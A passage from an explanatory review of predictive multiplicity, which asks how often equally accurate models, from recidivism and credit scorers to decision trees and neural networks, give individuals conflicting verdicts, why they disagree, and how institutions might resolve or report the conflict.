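| 1,100 logistic regressions with varied penalties | 10% | 7% |

An analyst who had only the second row might have told 90% of the defendants that their predictions did not depend on the choice of model. That would have been false for about a third of all defendants. The 1,100 regressions were similar because they all minimised the same smooth loss on the same data, and the penalty made only small differences between them.

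If a model of the same kind and practically the same accuracy gives a defendant the opposite verdict, then accuracy alone can't justify the verdict the defendant got. This is true however the other model was found, even if one objects that the exact count is misleading because no developer would have trained most of the classifiers that the exact method builds just to reverse one defendant's prediction. The exact row counts the defendants for whom such a model exists, and the other row counts those for whom a developer who tuned one setting would have found one.

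### Listing every good tree

Decision trees allow a more direct count, because a program can list the whole Rashomon set of small trees and compare their verdicts. In 2022 Xin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole set for sparse trees, which have few leaves (the end points that carry the verdicts).

Testing the trees one at a time is out of the question. With only 20 features and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, according to a figure that Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, quote from earlier work. The programs save effort by building trees from reusable parts. They score a tree T by its cost,

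C(T) = error rate of T + λ × number of leaves of T

where λ is the penalty for each leaf. A tree belongs to the Rashomon set if its cost is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest cost that any tree achieves. Here ε is a proportion of the best cost, whereas Marx and colleagues add a fixed number of percentage points to the error.

The difference matters when comparing results. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the best tree has four leaves and an error rate of 30%, for a penalized error of 0.38. With ε at 3%, the limit is about 0.391. A four-leaf tree can then be wrong on up to 31.1% of cases, but a three-leaf tree can be wrong on up to 33.1% because it has one fewer leaf penalty. The set can therefore contain simpler trees that are three percentage points less accurate than the best one, and some of the conflicting verdicts may come from these trees.

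The first question in a tree splits the cases into two groups that can be treated as separate problems. With a score of this form, the whole tree's score is the sum of the scores on the two sides. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) uses this to produce the trees in order, starting with the lowest score. Its program, SORTD, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and works out a further subtree only when it needs one. If the subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 on one side and 0.10 and 0.32 on the other, the first three whole trees score 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50.

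SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS in tests on 30 datasets. It produces the best trees first, so an analyst can stop it early and still have a valid Rashomon set, though for a narrower tolerance than intended. Ambiguity computed from that shorter list is a lower bound for the intended tolerance.

PRAXIS, a program by Heile and colleagues, trades guaranteed completeness for speed. For each question that could come next, it quickly completes the tree on both sides with a rough method and adds up the loss. If the total exceeds the limit, PRAXIS drops the question; otherwise it explores further. It misses some trees this way, because a better completion would sometimes have stayed under the limit. On each of 22 datasets, it recovered on average more than 98% of the trees in the complete list. The times below are for trees of depth up to five.

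| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Churn (customers who leave) | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

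Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit, so any conflict it finds is genuine. A count of ambiguous cases based on its output cannot be too high, but it may be too low, though probably not by much. TreeFARMS and SORTD give exact counts if they finish running, but only for small trees with yes-or-no features. Someone all these trees classify the same way might still get a different verdict from a deeper tree or a neural network.

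### Sampling neural networks

For neural networks, researchers can only sample the Rashomon set. The simplest way is to train the same network many times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and other chance events in training) and keep the models that score within the tolerance. This shows what other developers might have produced by following the same procedure, but each new model requires a full training run.

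Two other methods start from a trained network. Hsu, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different network, and the analyst keeps those that still perform well enough. Hsu and Calmon used the other method, weight perturbation, to estimate Rashomon capacity. The analyst picks a case and adjusts the weights in small steps to push its prediction towards a chosen class, stopping when the loss reaches the limit. This resembles the person-by-person search of Marx and colleagues, but it can get stuck, so its failure to reverse a prediction doesn't prove that no network within that limit could.

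All three methods give an incomplete pool of models, so the ambiguity and discrepancy computed from it are only lower bounds.

### How close a small set can come

A lower bound is of little use if it might be 10% when the true figure is 44%, but a recent comparison suggests that a few hundred models can get much closer if they are varied enough. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained small sets of decision trees in the ordinary way and checked them against the complete lists from TreeFARMS. On COMPAS, the more than two million trees found by TreeFARMS gave an ambiguity of 52%, and 500 ordinarily trained trees gave 48%.

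They attribute this to varying the training data as well as the settings. In one experiment, they generated data in which half the cases lay in a region where the two labels were completely mixed, so a good set of models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 trees with different settings on the same 8,000 cases, and the trees behaved similarly even in the mixed region. Then they trained only 200 trees, each on its own random sample of 800 cases from the same data, and these revealed much more of the conflict.

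The pattern was similar on American census data, where the task was to predict whether someone has a job. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees under each of several conditions. Trees trained on the same cases revealed the least conflict, and resampling the cases for each tree revealed about as much as collecting a new dataset for each. But both experiments used a very wide tolerance of ten percentage points. A tree trained on only a sample of the data easily qualifies at that level, while at one percentage point an analyst would have to discard many more trees.

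This result is compatible with that of Arslan and colleagues, which seems to show the opposite. They trained regression trees, which predict a number, on one random sample of the data after another, and found orders of magnitude fewer members of the Rashomon set than SORTD did. But two trees can use different splits and still classify everyone in the same way, or reverse the predictions of the same few people. The 500 trees on COMPAS were less than 0.03% of the complete set, yet they exposed 92% of its ambiguous cases. A small set needs at least one tree with a conflicting prediction for each ambiguous person, and a single tree can provide that for many people.

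This also helps explain why the 1,100 regressions did so badly. They were all trained on the same data and differed in one kind of setting, much like the 10,000 trees that hardly disagreed. The comparison is loose, since one study used linear classifiers and the other used trees, but it suggests that an analyst with limited time should vary the data before adding more models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues had a legal reason to look for a method that needs little computation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document their accuracy. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" as well as the overall level. The article on information for deployers, the organisations that use a system, contains a similar phrase. Overall accuracy can't meet this requirement,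 so Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using the conflict ratio, the share of equally good models that are in the minority on a person's case. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Computing it doesn't require the correct label, so a deployer can use it for a new applicant.

Their reading of the Act is open to dispute, because both provisions also mention groups of persons, and a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues also concede that the Act gives no criteria for selecting the persons. The conflict ratio is better at identifying unreliable verdicts than at confirming reliable ones. If half of the good models would reject an applicant and half would not, the rejection is clearly unreliable. If they all agree, they may all be making the same mistake, or the set may be too uniform to reveal the conflict, as Frohnapfel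 and colleagues warn.

The small sets were also less reliable for measuring the degree of conflict than for detecting it. When Frohnapfel and colleagues counted only people whose conflict ratio exceeded a threshold, the ordinary trees gave figures that were too high on COMPAS and on student dropout data, and mostly too low on a European social survey. TreeFARMS weights every tree in the set equally, whereas ordinary training produces some kinds of tree far more often than others.

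### Two ordinarily trained models

A case counts as ambiguous if even one model gives a different prediction, so an ambiguity of 44%, even if exact, doesn't mean that two competent developers would disagree about 44% of defendants. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues studied how much a prediction varies when training is repeated. They derived their measure of agreement, self-consistency, from the variance between models' predictions.

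Self-consistency counts every model the training procedure produces, including those that an error tolerance would exclude. Cooper and colleagues see this as an advantage. In their view, multiplicity research has similar aims but places the arbitrariness in the developer's choice of model, whereas they place it in the training process itself. The drawback is that some of the disagreement may come from less accurate models.

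Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), illustrates the idea with 100 random forests, models in which many decision trees vote on each case. Each forest learned from a different random sample of the data. All 100 made the same prediction for one person, but they were so divided on another that Cooper calls the prediction arbitrary. Someone who trained only one forest would have seen a single prediction for each person and no sign that the second was less settled. Cooper also trained 101 forests on the COMPAS dataset and repeated this ten times. The estimates of self-consistency, or how much the forests agree, were very similar each time, so about a hundred models seem to be enough to measure this disagreement.

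*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) gave more reassuring results than the American records had. It examined RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff judge the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and established for each one whether the person had returned to prison under a new sentence within five years, a stricter criterion than rearrest. They then trained possible replacements for the existing model and tested them on the 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

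The new models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features. Singh and Castillo required that worse indicators never lower a person's score, and they searched for models whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups. Ten searches from different starting points produced 78 models within one percentage point of the best. The models often gave quite different points to the same feature. Even so, two models picked at random gave a randomly chosen person the same verdict 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people.

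Singh and Castillo compare the observed agreement of 91% with the lowest that was mathematically possible. If r of K models are wrong about a case, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about it. For a given average error, the most pairs disagree when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. For example, if 78 models are each wrong on 35% of cases, about the test error of the point-scoring models, two random models must agree at least 54% of the time. The observed agreement is far higher because the models mostly got the same people wrong.

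The contrast with the American results shrinks when one compares the same measure. If the 78 models are not unanimous about a person, at least one of them gives a different verdict from whichever model serves as the baseline, so the share of people without a unanimous verdict is the ambiguity of this set. It was a little over 30%, against 44% on the COMPAS arrest data. The 2020 study has no counterpart to the average disagreement of 9%. Its 17% was the disagreement between the baseline and the model that differed from it most, which one would expect to be higher than an average over pairs of models.

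The two Catalan figures also show how lopsided the disagreement was. Random pairs of models disagreed on 9% of all cases, and every disagreement fell within the contested 30%, so pairs disagreed on about 30% of the contested cases. The rate would be the same if about 14 of the 78 models differed from the other 64 on each contested case. For most people in the contested group, a clear majority of models therefore gave the same verdict, although for some the models must have been more evenly split.

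The Catalan ambiguity may be an underestimate. The searches ran for a limited time, there is no proof that they found the best models, and Singh and Castillo kept only the models that came close to the best on fairness. A complete list of equally accurate scoring systems would probably include more that give conflicting verdicts. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the conflict, since earlier studies accepted any model that was accurate enough. Their result is good evidence that many different models can give mostly the same verdicts, but even in this restricted set, the verdicts for more than 560 of the 1,881 people depended on the choice of model.

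### Credit and language models

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measures how often competing models in banking contradict the best one. It uses nine public datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 cases, covering outcomes such as loan defaults and company bankruptcies. For each dataset, a program trained up to 20 models, including neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. On average, the competing models contradicted the best model on 6.2% of cases with the more common outcome and 13.8% of cases with the rarer one.

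This study used a looser standard for equally good models than the recidivism studies did. Cavus compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, and kept every model whose AUC was at least 95% of the best. On four of the nine datasets, every model met this standard. A model with a high AUC can also give poor verdicts, because it can rank the applicants correctly and still give nearly all of them a risk below 50%. Two models with the same ranking can therefore disagree about many applicants just because one gives higher probabilities throughout.

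Part of the conflict seems to have come from this. Cavus adjusted each model's probabilities to match how often the outcome occurred, which is called calibration. With the simplest of three methods, the average disagreement fell from 6.2% to 2.1% for the common outcome and from 13.8% to 8.4% for the rare one. But calibration increased the disagreement on two datasets of about 1,000 cases, apparently because there were too few cases.

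Banerjee and colleagues studied language models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. All the versions for a task started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed. The seed affected the small newly added part of the network and random choices such as the order of the examples.

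Banerjee and colleagues tested what happens when a system relies on one version to decide which cases a human should check. In the sentence task, the average of 100 versions was wrong on about 17% of the pairs. When the system used a single version, about 40% of that version's mistakes went unreviewed. With three versions the figure was about 25%, and with all 100 it was about 15%. These percentages are shares of errors, so they can't be compared with an ambiguity of 44%. They show that one version is often stable and confident about a case it gets wrong, and that averaging it with versions from other seeds reveals many of these cases.

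### Unequal shares of the conflict

The overall figures can hide large differences between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions from models within one percentage point of the best, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. They conclude that a group with more conflicting predictions is more exposed to the developer's choice of model, and more likely to suffer if the developer never looks for alternatives.

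Ambiguity counts defendants whose prediction a competing model would change in either direction, from "will reoffend" to "will not" or the reverse. The 72.9% may therefore include people who would get a less favorable prediction from another model, so the figure doesn't show who would gain from a different choice. To find out whether the choice of model harms a group, one would have to count the two kinds of change separately.

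In credit data, models disagree more about cases with the rarer outcome, such as borrowers who default. Cavus describes this as a burden on minority subpopulations, but the minority here is defined by outcome. These borrowers may belong to any social group, and nobody knows who they are when the bank makes its decision. In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo compared people by age, sex and nationality. They found that agreement between their models stayed well above the theoretical minimum in these groups too, so a disparity as large as the one in the COMPAS data is not inevitable in recidivism prediction.

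## Why do equally accurate models disagree, and on which cases?

Equally accurate models disagree when the training data are consistent with more than one prediction for some cases. The recorded features may not determine the outcome, the data may include too few cases of a certain kind, two features may carry the same information, or the models may be too simple to fit the pattern. Chance in training often determines which of the equally good models a developer gets.

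### Why the data leave verdicts open

Suppose that 5% of a bank's applicants have identical records and that 55% of this group repay their loans. A model has to give the whole group one verdict. "Will repay" is wrong for 45% of the group and "will default" for 55%, so a model that switches to "will default" for this group alone raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. At a tolerance of one point, both models count as equally good. More generally, if a group makes up a share s of all cases and a share p of the group has its more common label, reversing the group's verdict raises the error rate by

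s × (2p − 1)

The increase is small if the group's labels are almost evenly split or if the group itself is small.

Rudin calls a problem noisy if cases with the same features can have different outcomes. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because the photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. Predicting which of New York's manholes would catch fire or explode was very noisy, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how noise can lead to many good models. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable, so complex models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one. This explains why there are many good models,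 but not how much their predictions differ.

Models can also conflict when the data has no noise. In the example of 100 points at the corners of a square, the two features determine every label, but four linear classifiers still tie because no straight line fits the pattern. A decision tree that splits on both features classifies all 100 points correctly, so the tie disappears once the model class includes such trees. Surrogates can have the same problem. An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the outputs a surrogate has to reproduce contain no noise, but a short rule list may be too simple to reproduce them all.

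Equally accurate models can also disagree about cases that fall in a gap in the data. Suppose a panel has labelled acts of property damage. It called every act that cost the owner less than £10 "not wrong" and every act that cost more than £1,000 "wrong", and there were no acts in between. A rule with a cut-off at £50 and a rule with a cut-off at £500 both fit these labels perfectly, but they disagree about an act that cost £200. A label for one such act would rule out one of the rules.

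More data help only if the competing models predict them differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic and then fitted the same equations to its early infection counts. Early growth depends on the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with D = 5 therefore gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.4 with D = 10. In the simulation, two such pairs matched the early counts equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Choosing between them would have required later counts, since more early ones would hardly have helped.

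Features that can substitute for one another cause a similar problem. Rules A and B fitted acts 1 to 8 equally well because every harmful act among them also broke a promise. Genetic data contain many such features, because some variants nearly always occur together. D'Amour's team built 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye. Each model used one variant from every cluster of related variants, and the choice of variants differed between models. The models did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on people outside that group. A model's rank among the British was only weakly correlated with its rank elsewhere (rank correlation 0.135).

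### What chance in training adds

Chance in training mostly determines which of several models that fit the data equally well is produced. In the epidemic example, the forecast depended on the algorithm's starting guess for the length of infection. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so its starting weights don't matter if training runs to the end, though many other models may be equally accurate. Training a neural network can lead to many different solutions, so chance matters much more.

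In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues reported an experiment that separated three sources of chance in training: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout. Three of their datasets consisted of numerical features taken from spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms. The other two were image collections, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). For each dataset, they trained 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, 100 only in order, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They repeated this at four batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes between adjustments of its weights), for a total of 8,000 networks. Batch size was fixed within each comparison and had little effect on accuracy.

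On the numerical datasets, varying only the starting weights produced more ambiguity than varying only the order or only dropout, and about as much as varying all three. Accuracy also varied more between networks with different starting weights. For spoken letters at a batch size of 64, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 percentage points with varied weights, 1.1 with varied order and 0.8 with varied dropout. This wider spread explains why the networks with varied weights often formed a smaller Rashomon set, even though they disagreed more.

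On the images, the source of chance made much less difference. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether the contrast with the numerical datasets comes from the data or the networks, because they used a different kind of network for images. They also used the same random seed whenever they held the starting weights fixed, and a different fixed start might have led to more or less disagreement.

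Developers' choices also affect whether models disagree. Ganesh and colleagues point out that developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random seed, and others by convention, such as using a popular type of model. Shared conventions can hide multiplicity, because different developers' models may agree even though equally good alternatives would disagree.

### Inputs unlike the test set

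D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may still behave differently on other inputs. Some may fail where others don't, and the test set doesn't show which. A different problem arises when a flaw in the data misleads every good model. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs does better on the test set if it relies on the ink, so all the best models will tend to fail on unmarked skin.

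D'Amour's team found this kind of disagreement in networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten networks that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type.

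They also trained 50 image classifiers that each correctly classified about 76% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16% of the photographs. They disagreed more on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in less usual positions and settings. Pairs disagreed on 51% of its photographs, compared with 25% of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell to 26% but varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between networks, so comparing accuracy on this second test set would not have revealed most of the disagreement either.

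### Disagreement and error

Two models that are each wrong on 20% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that pairs of neural networks tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong, which in this example would be about 20% of cases. Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed this in models trained on separate datasets, and Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly held even for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. If the rule is reliable, a developer can estimate a network's error on unlabeled cases by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree.

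Their explanation depends on calibration. Take all the cases that a share q of the networks call "wrong". Two networks picked at random disagree on such a case with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The networks are calibrated as a group if a share q of these cases have the label "wrong". The probability that a random network predicts "not wrong" and the label is "wrong" is then q(1 − q), and the opposite mistake is equally likely. The total error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. If q is 80%, both are 32%. But if all of these cases had the label "wrong", the networks would not be calibrated, and their error would be 20% while their disagreement stayed at 32%.

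The table's CIFAR-10 figures come from Jiang and colleagues. The ImageNet and ObjectNet figures come from D'Amour's team, who weren't testing this rule.

| Networks | Images | Average error | Disagreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Different starting weights only | CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Different order of examples only | CIFAR-10 | 33.5% | 30.2% |
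| 50 networks with different seeds | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| 50 networks with different seeds | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| 30 larger networks with shared early training | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| 30 larger networks with shared early training | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

The rule works well on CIFAR-10. Starting weights and order also have almost the same effect there, as in the 2026 experiment on images. The rule works badly for the other networks, which disagreed much less often than they were wrong. Like the Catalan scoring systems, these networks mostly got the same cases wrong.

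Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition is hard to rely on. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included cases with more disagreement, and was worse still on images from a different dataset. A developer also needs labels to check calibration, and with labels they could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) adds that this line of research does not establish when independently trained models will agree.

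### Where the conflicts lie

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used artificial data to find out which cases competing models disagree on. They counted a case as ambiguous if a competing model could shift its estimated risk by at least 20 percentage points. When they spread out the two classes to increase the overlap, the share of ambiguous cases rose from 1% to 21%. Most of the ambiguous cases lay near the boundary between the classes or far from other cases. An isolated case was much less likely to be ambiguous if it also lay far from the boundary.

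They then created a majority and a minority whose features related to the outcome in different ways, so that no single linear boundary could classify both well. When the majority was ten times as large, the minority had much higher ambiguity. This fits the formula for the bank's applicants, since changing a model's predictions for a small group lowers its overall accuracy only slightly.

Real records showed similar patterns. Across the datasets, fewer than 10% of cases with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. In a breast-cancer dataset, every case with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. This is partly because logistic regression converts a score into a probability, and a given change in the score moves the probability most near 50%. Raising an estimate from 50% to 70% takes a 0.85 increase in the score, while raising it from 5% to 25% takes a 1.85 increase.

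Apicella and colleagues mapped the disagreement between models on each test case. They found it concentrated in a minority of cases on several datasets, but spread more widely on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

### Is a disputed case a hard one?

Good models can disagree about a case because the available information doesn't settle the right answer, or because of what the models failed to learn. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a case is intrinsically hard. Kirsch and Gal point out that the disagreement rate combines both kinds of uncertainty. On familiar kinds of input, it mainly reflects ambiguity in the cases themselves, but on unfamiliar ones, gaps in what the models learned can add to it.

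Models can disagree on cases that people find easy. The networks disagreed on half of ObjectNet's photographs, although people generally have little trouble recognising objects in changed positions and settings. The panel may find the act that cost £200 equally easy to judge, and the two rules disagree about it only because nobody has labelled an act like it.

Models can agree on a case even when its outcome is hard to predict. Suppose 60% of a large group of loan applicants with identical records repay. With enough data, every good model will predict that all of them repay and will be wrong about 40% of them.

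Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks disagreed more often than they erred on many cases, and less often on many others. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the overall rates of disagreement and error could match even though disagreement was a poor guide to error on a single case. This finding contradicts a simple theory, discussed by Jiang and colleagues, that would have supported the inference. In that theory, every case is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, which would make disagreement equal error on each case.

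Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at a case more closely, but it doesn't show why the models disagree. To find the cause, an analyst can check whether the training data contain similar cases, whether those cases have conflicting labels, and whether a richer class of models still disagrees. The same checks matter for moral dilemmas, because networks may disagree about a dilemma only because their training data contain few like it.

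### Which conflicts more data would remove

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information loss in data. Some information is lost because the data describe the world only partly and some outcomes remain random, and collecting more cases of the same kind cannot recover it. The rest is lost because the sample is finite, and better data or algorithms can reduce this loss.

Both can affect the same group of the bank's applicants. Suppose the baseline's error rate is 25% and the analyst sets the tolerance at one standard error. If 55% of the group repay, reversing the group's verdict raises the overall error rate by half a percentage point, and the tolerance falls below that at about 7,500 cases. If 51% repay, the increase is a tenth of a point and the analyst needs about 187,500 cases. If exactly half repay, reversing the verdict leaves the error rate unchanged, so no number of cases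 will settle which verdict is better. Recording another feature, such as income, might still settle it by splitting the group into people who mostly repay and people who mostly don't.

Resolving other conflicts takes particular kinds of data or a different model. Labelled acts that cause harm without breaking a promise would help tell rules A and B apart, but more acts that do both would not. Breaking the tie between the four linear classifiers requires a richer class of models. If a panel splits evenly on a moral case, asking more people like them would only measure the split more precisely.

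## Can the conflict be resolved, and is anyone wronged by it?

A bank has to give each applicant one verdict, even if its good models still disagree after it has collected all the data it can. Training more accurate models may not help. Black and colleagues prove that models would converge if they came close enough to the best possible predictions, but models in use are rarely that close. Developers often improve accuracy with more complex models, which are more sensitive to chance in training, so disagreement can grow as accuracy improves. The bank therefore needs another way to settle the disputed cases.

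### Choosing by a second standard

A developer can choose among equally accurate models by some other standard, such as fairness. Black and colleagues recommend writing down everything a model must do besides being accurate, in a list they call a meta-rule. For a loan model, it might require accuracy above 95%, features taken only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal approval rates across demographic groups among people who would repay. The developer should also record the reason for each requirement and how much time, money and data were available for the search for a model. A regulator or a refused applicant can then judge whether the search was thorough enough.

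Multiplicity makes such demands easier to meet, because a developer may be able to narrow the gap between groups without losing accuracy. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that this wrongs nobody, since nobody is entitled to a particular model's decision when another model is just as accurate. Black and colleagues also saw legal pressure to look for the fairer model. In 2022, the official commentary on the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibited practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless they served a business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap is such a means, so a lender that never searched for one ran a legal risk.

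A second standard narrows the choice but may still leave more than one model. Marx and colleagues applied one to the COMPAS data and found that 102 models remained. Like accuracy, fairness measures are averages, so models that tie on them can still disagree about individuals. The developer could keep adding standards until only one model is left, but the last few standards might be hard to defend as reasons for refusing someone a loan.

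### Voting and drawing lots

The bank can also take a majority vote of the remaining models. The majority verdict disagrees less often, on average, with a model drawn at random from the set than any other predictor does. Black and colleagues recommend it for a central authority such as a government, which has a special duty to be consistent. If the models produce probabilities, the bank can average them instead. Either way, it has to train and run many models, and an applicant whom 51 of 100 models reject gets the same rejection as one whom all 100 reject. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, warn that combining models hides the conflict and makes a decision harder to challenge.

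The bank can use chance in two ways. It can draw a new model for each case, so that a person's chance of each verdict equals the share of models that give it. Black and colleagues think this suits low-stakes, repeated decisions. If 70% of the models predict that a web user prefers credit card advertisements and 30% predict car advertisements, the user sees credit card advertisements 70% of the time. The bank can also draw one model and apply it to everyone. Black and colleagues suggest this for hiring and lending, where several firms decide separately, because if all the firms used the same majority vote, an applicant who lost it would be rejected everywhere.

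### Referral and reporting

A system can also decline to make a prediction when the models disagree. Meyer and colleagues note that such proposals rarely explain what happens next, and a loan applicant who gets no decision usually gets no loan. Someone then has to decide the case, and that person may know something relevant that the recorded features leave out, but expert time is expensive. On the COMPAS arrest data, a court that referred every defendant on whom the models disagree would send 44% of all defendants to a person. It could refer only the cases on which the models split fairly evenly, but it would then have to justify the cut-off. Experts may also disagree with each other about a case.

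Reporting the conflict is much easier than resolving it. Meyer and colleagues suggest that standard software could warn developers about it automatically and that a model's documentation could state the share of test cases affected. Reporting doesn't change any verdicts, though, and a refused applicant can't learn from an overall figure whether the models disagreed about their own case. That would take a figure for each person, such as the conflict ratio that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose.

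### Reconciling two models

The remedies so far leave the models as they are. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, instead use the disagreement between two models to improve them. Their procedure works on probabilities and has four steps:

1. Find the cases where the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen gap d. Separate those where the first model is higher from those where the second is higher.
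2. For each group, compare each model's average probability with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred.
3. Take the model that is clearly wrong about a group and shift its predictions for that group until their average matches the outcomes.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than d on less than a chosen share a of all cases.

Step 2 works because two models cannot both be right about a group if one predicts higher than the other by more than d on every case. Their average predictions then also differ by more than d, so at least one average is more than d/2 away from the observed share.

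Suppose that for 100 of a bank's 1,000 applicants, model 1 gives a 60% chance of default and model 2 gives 30%, and that 35 of the 100 default. Model 1 is 25 points too high and model 2 is five points too low, so the procedure lowers model 1's predictions for this group to 35%. This reduces model 1's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), by

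share of cases in the group × shift² = 0.10 × 0.25² = 0.00625

Every correction lowers one model's score by at least a fixed amount, and no score can fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop. If B₁ and B₂ are the two initial scores, it takes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(a·d²) rounds.

This can be reconciled with the example of 100 points on which four linear classifiers tied. Roth and colleagues explain that such ties arise because developers restrict themselves to one class of models, and a corrected model need not belong to that class. If a positive verdict is treated as a probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, classifiers a and d from that example disagree in opposite directions at two corners, so the procedure treats the corners as separate groups. It corrects a's mistake at one corner and d's at the other. Both models are then right about all 100 points, which no linear classifier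 can be.

Classifiers a and b also disagree at two corners, but a is positive at both, so the corners form a single group. Because half of the group's points have a positive label, the procedure moves both models' predictions to 50% for the whole group. The models then agree and have lower squared errors, but neither gives a definite prediction for 50 points whose labels the features fully determine.

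Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. For example, no one can tell from records of rainy days whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God settled each day's weather in advance by a random draw. The procedure also assumes that both sides accept the same data, so it cannot help people who dispute the labels.

Two probabilities can also differ by no more than d and still fall on opposite sides of the decision cut-off. Du, Ngo and Wu extended the procedure in 2024 so that the models also agree on the action to take.

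Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, a man in the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is no comfort to him. Roth and colleagues answer that there are few people like Kasey, so an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the more favourable prediction. Reconciliation thus makes referral practical, which it would not be if the models disagreed about half of the population.

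### Making a whole set agree

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for lending, recidivism, income and similar tasks. The models in each pair were similarly accurate, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. The procedure finished within seven rounds every time, although the formula allowed hundreds or thousands. It usually left no disagreement on test cases not used for the corrections.

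To merge more than two models, the procedure reconciles two of them, keeps one of the results, reconciles it with a third model, and so on. The outcome depends on the order. On census data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155. On COMPAS, changing the order could change the remaining ambiguity and discrepancy, measured here as differences in probability, by more than 0.1. Someone still has to choose the order, and that choice affects individual predictions.

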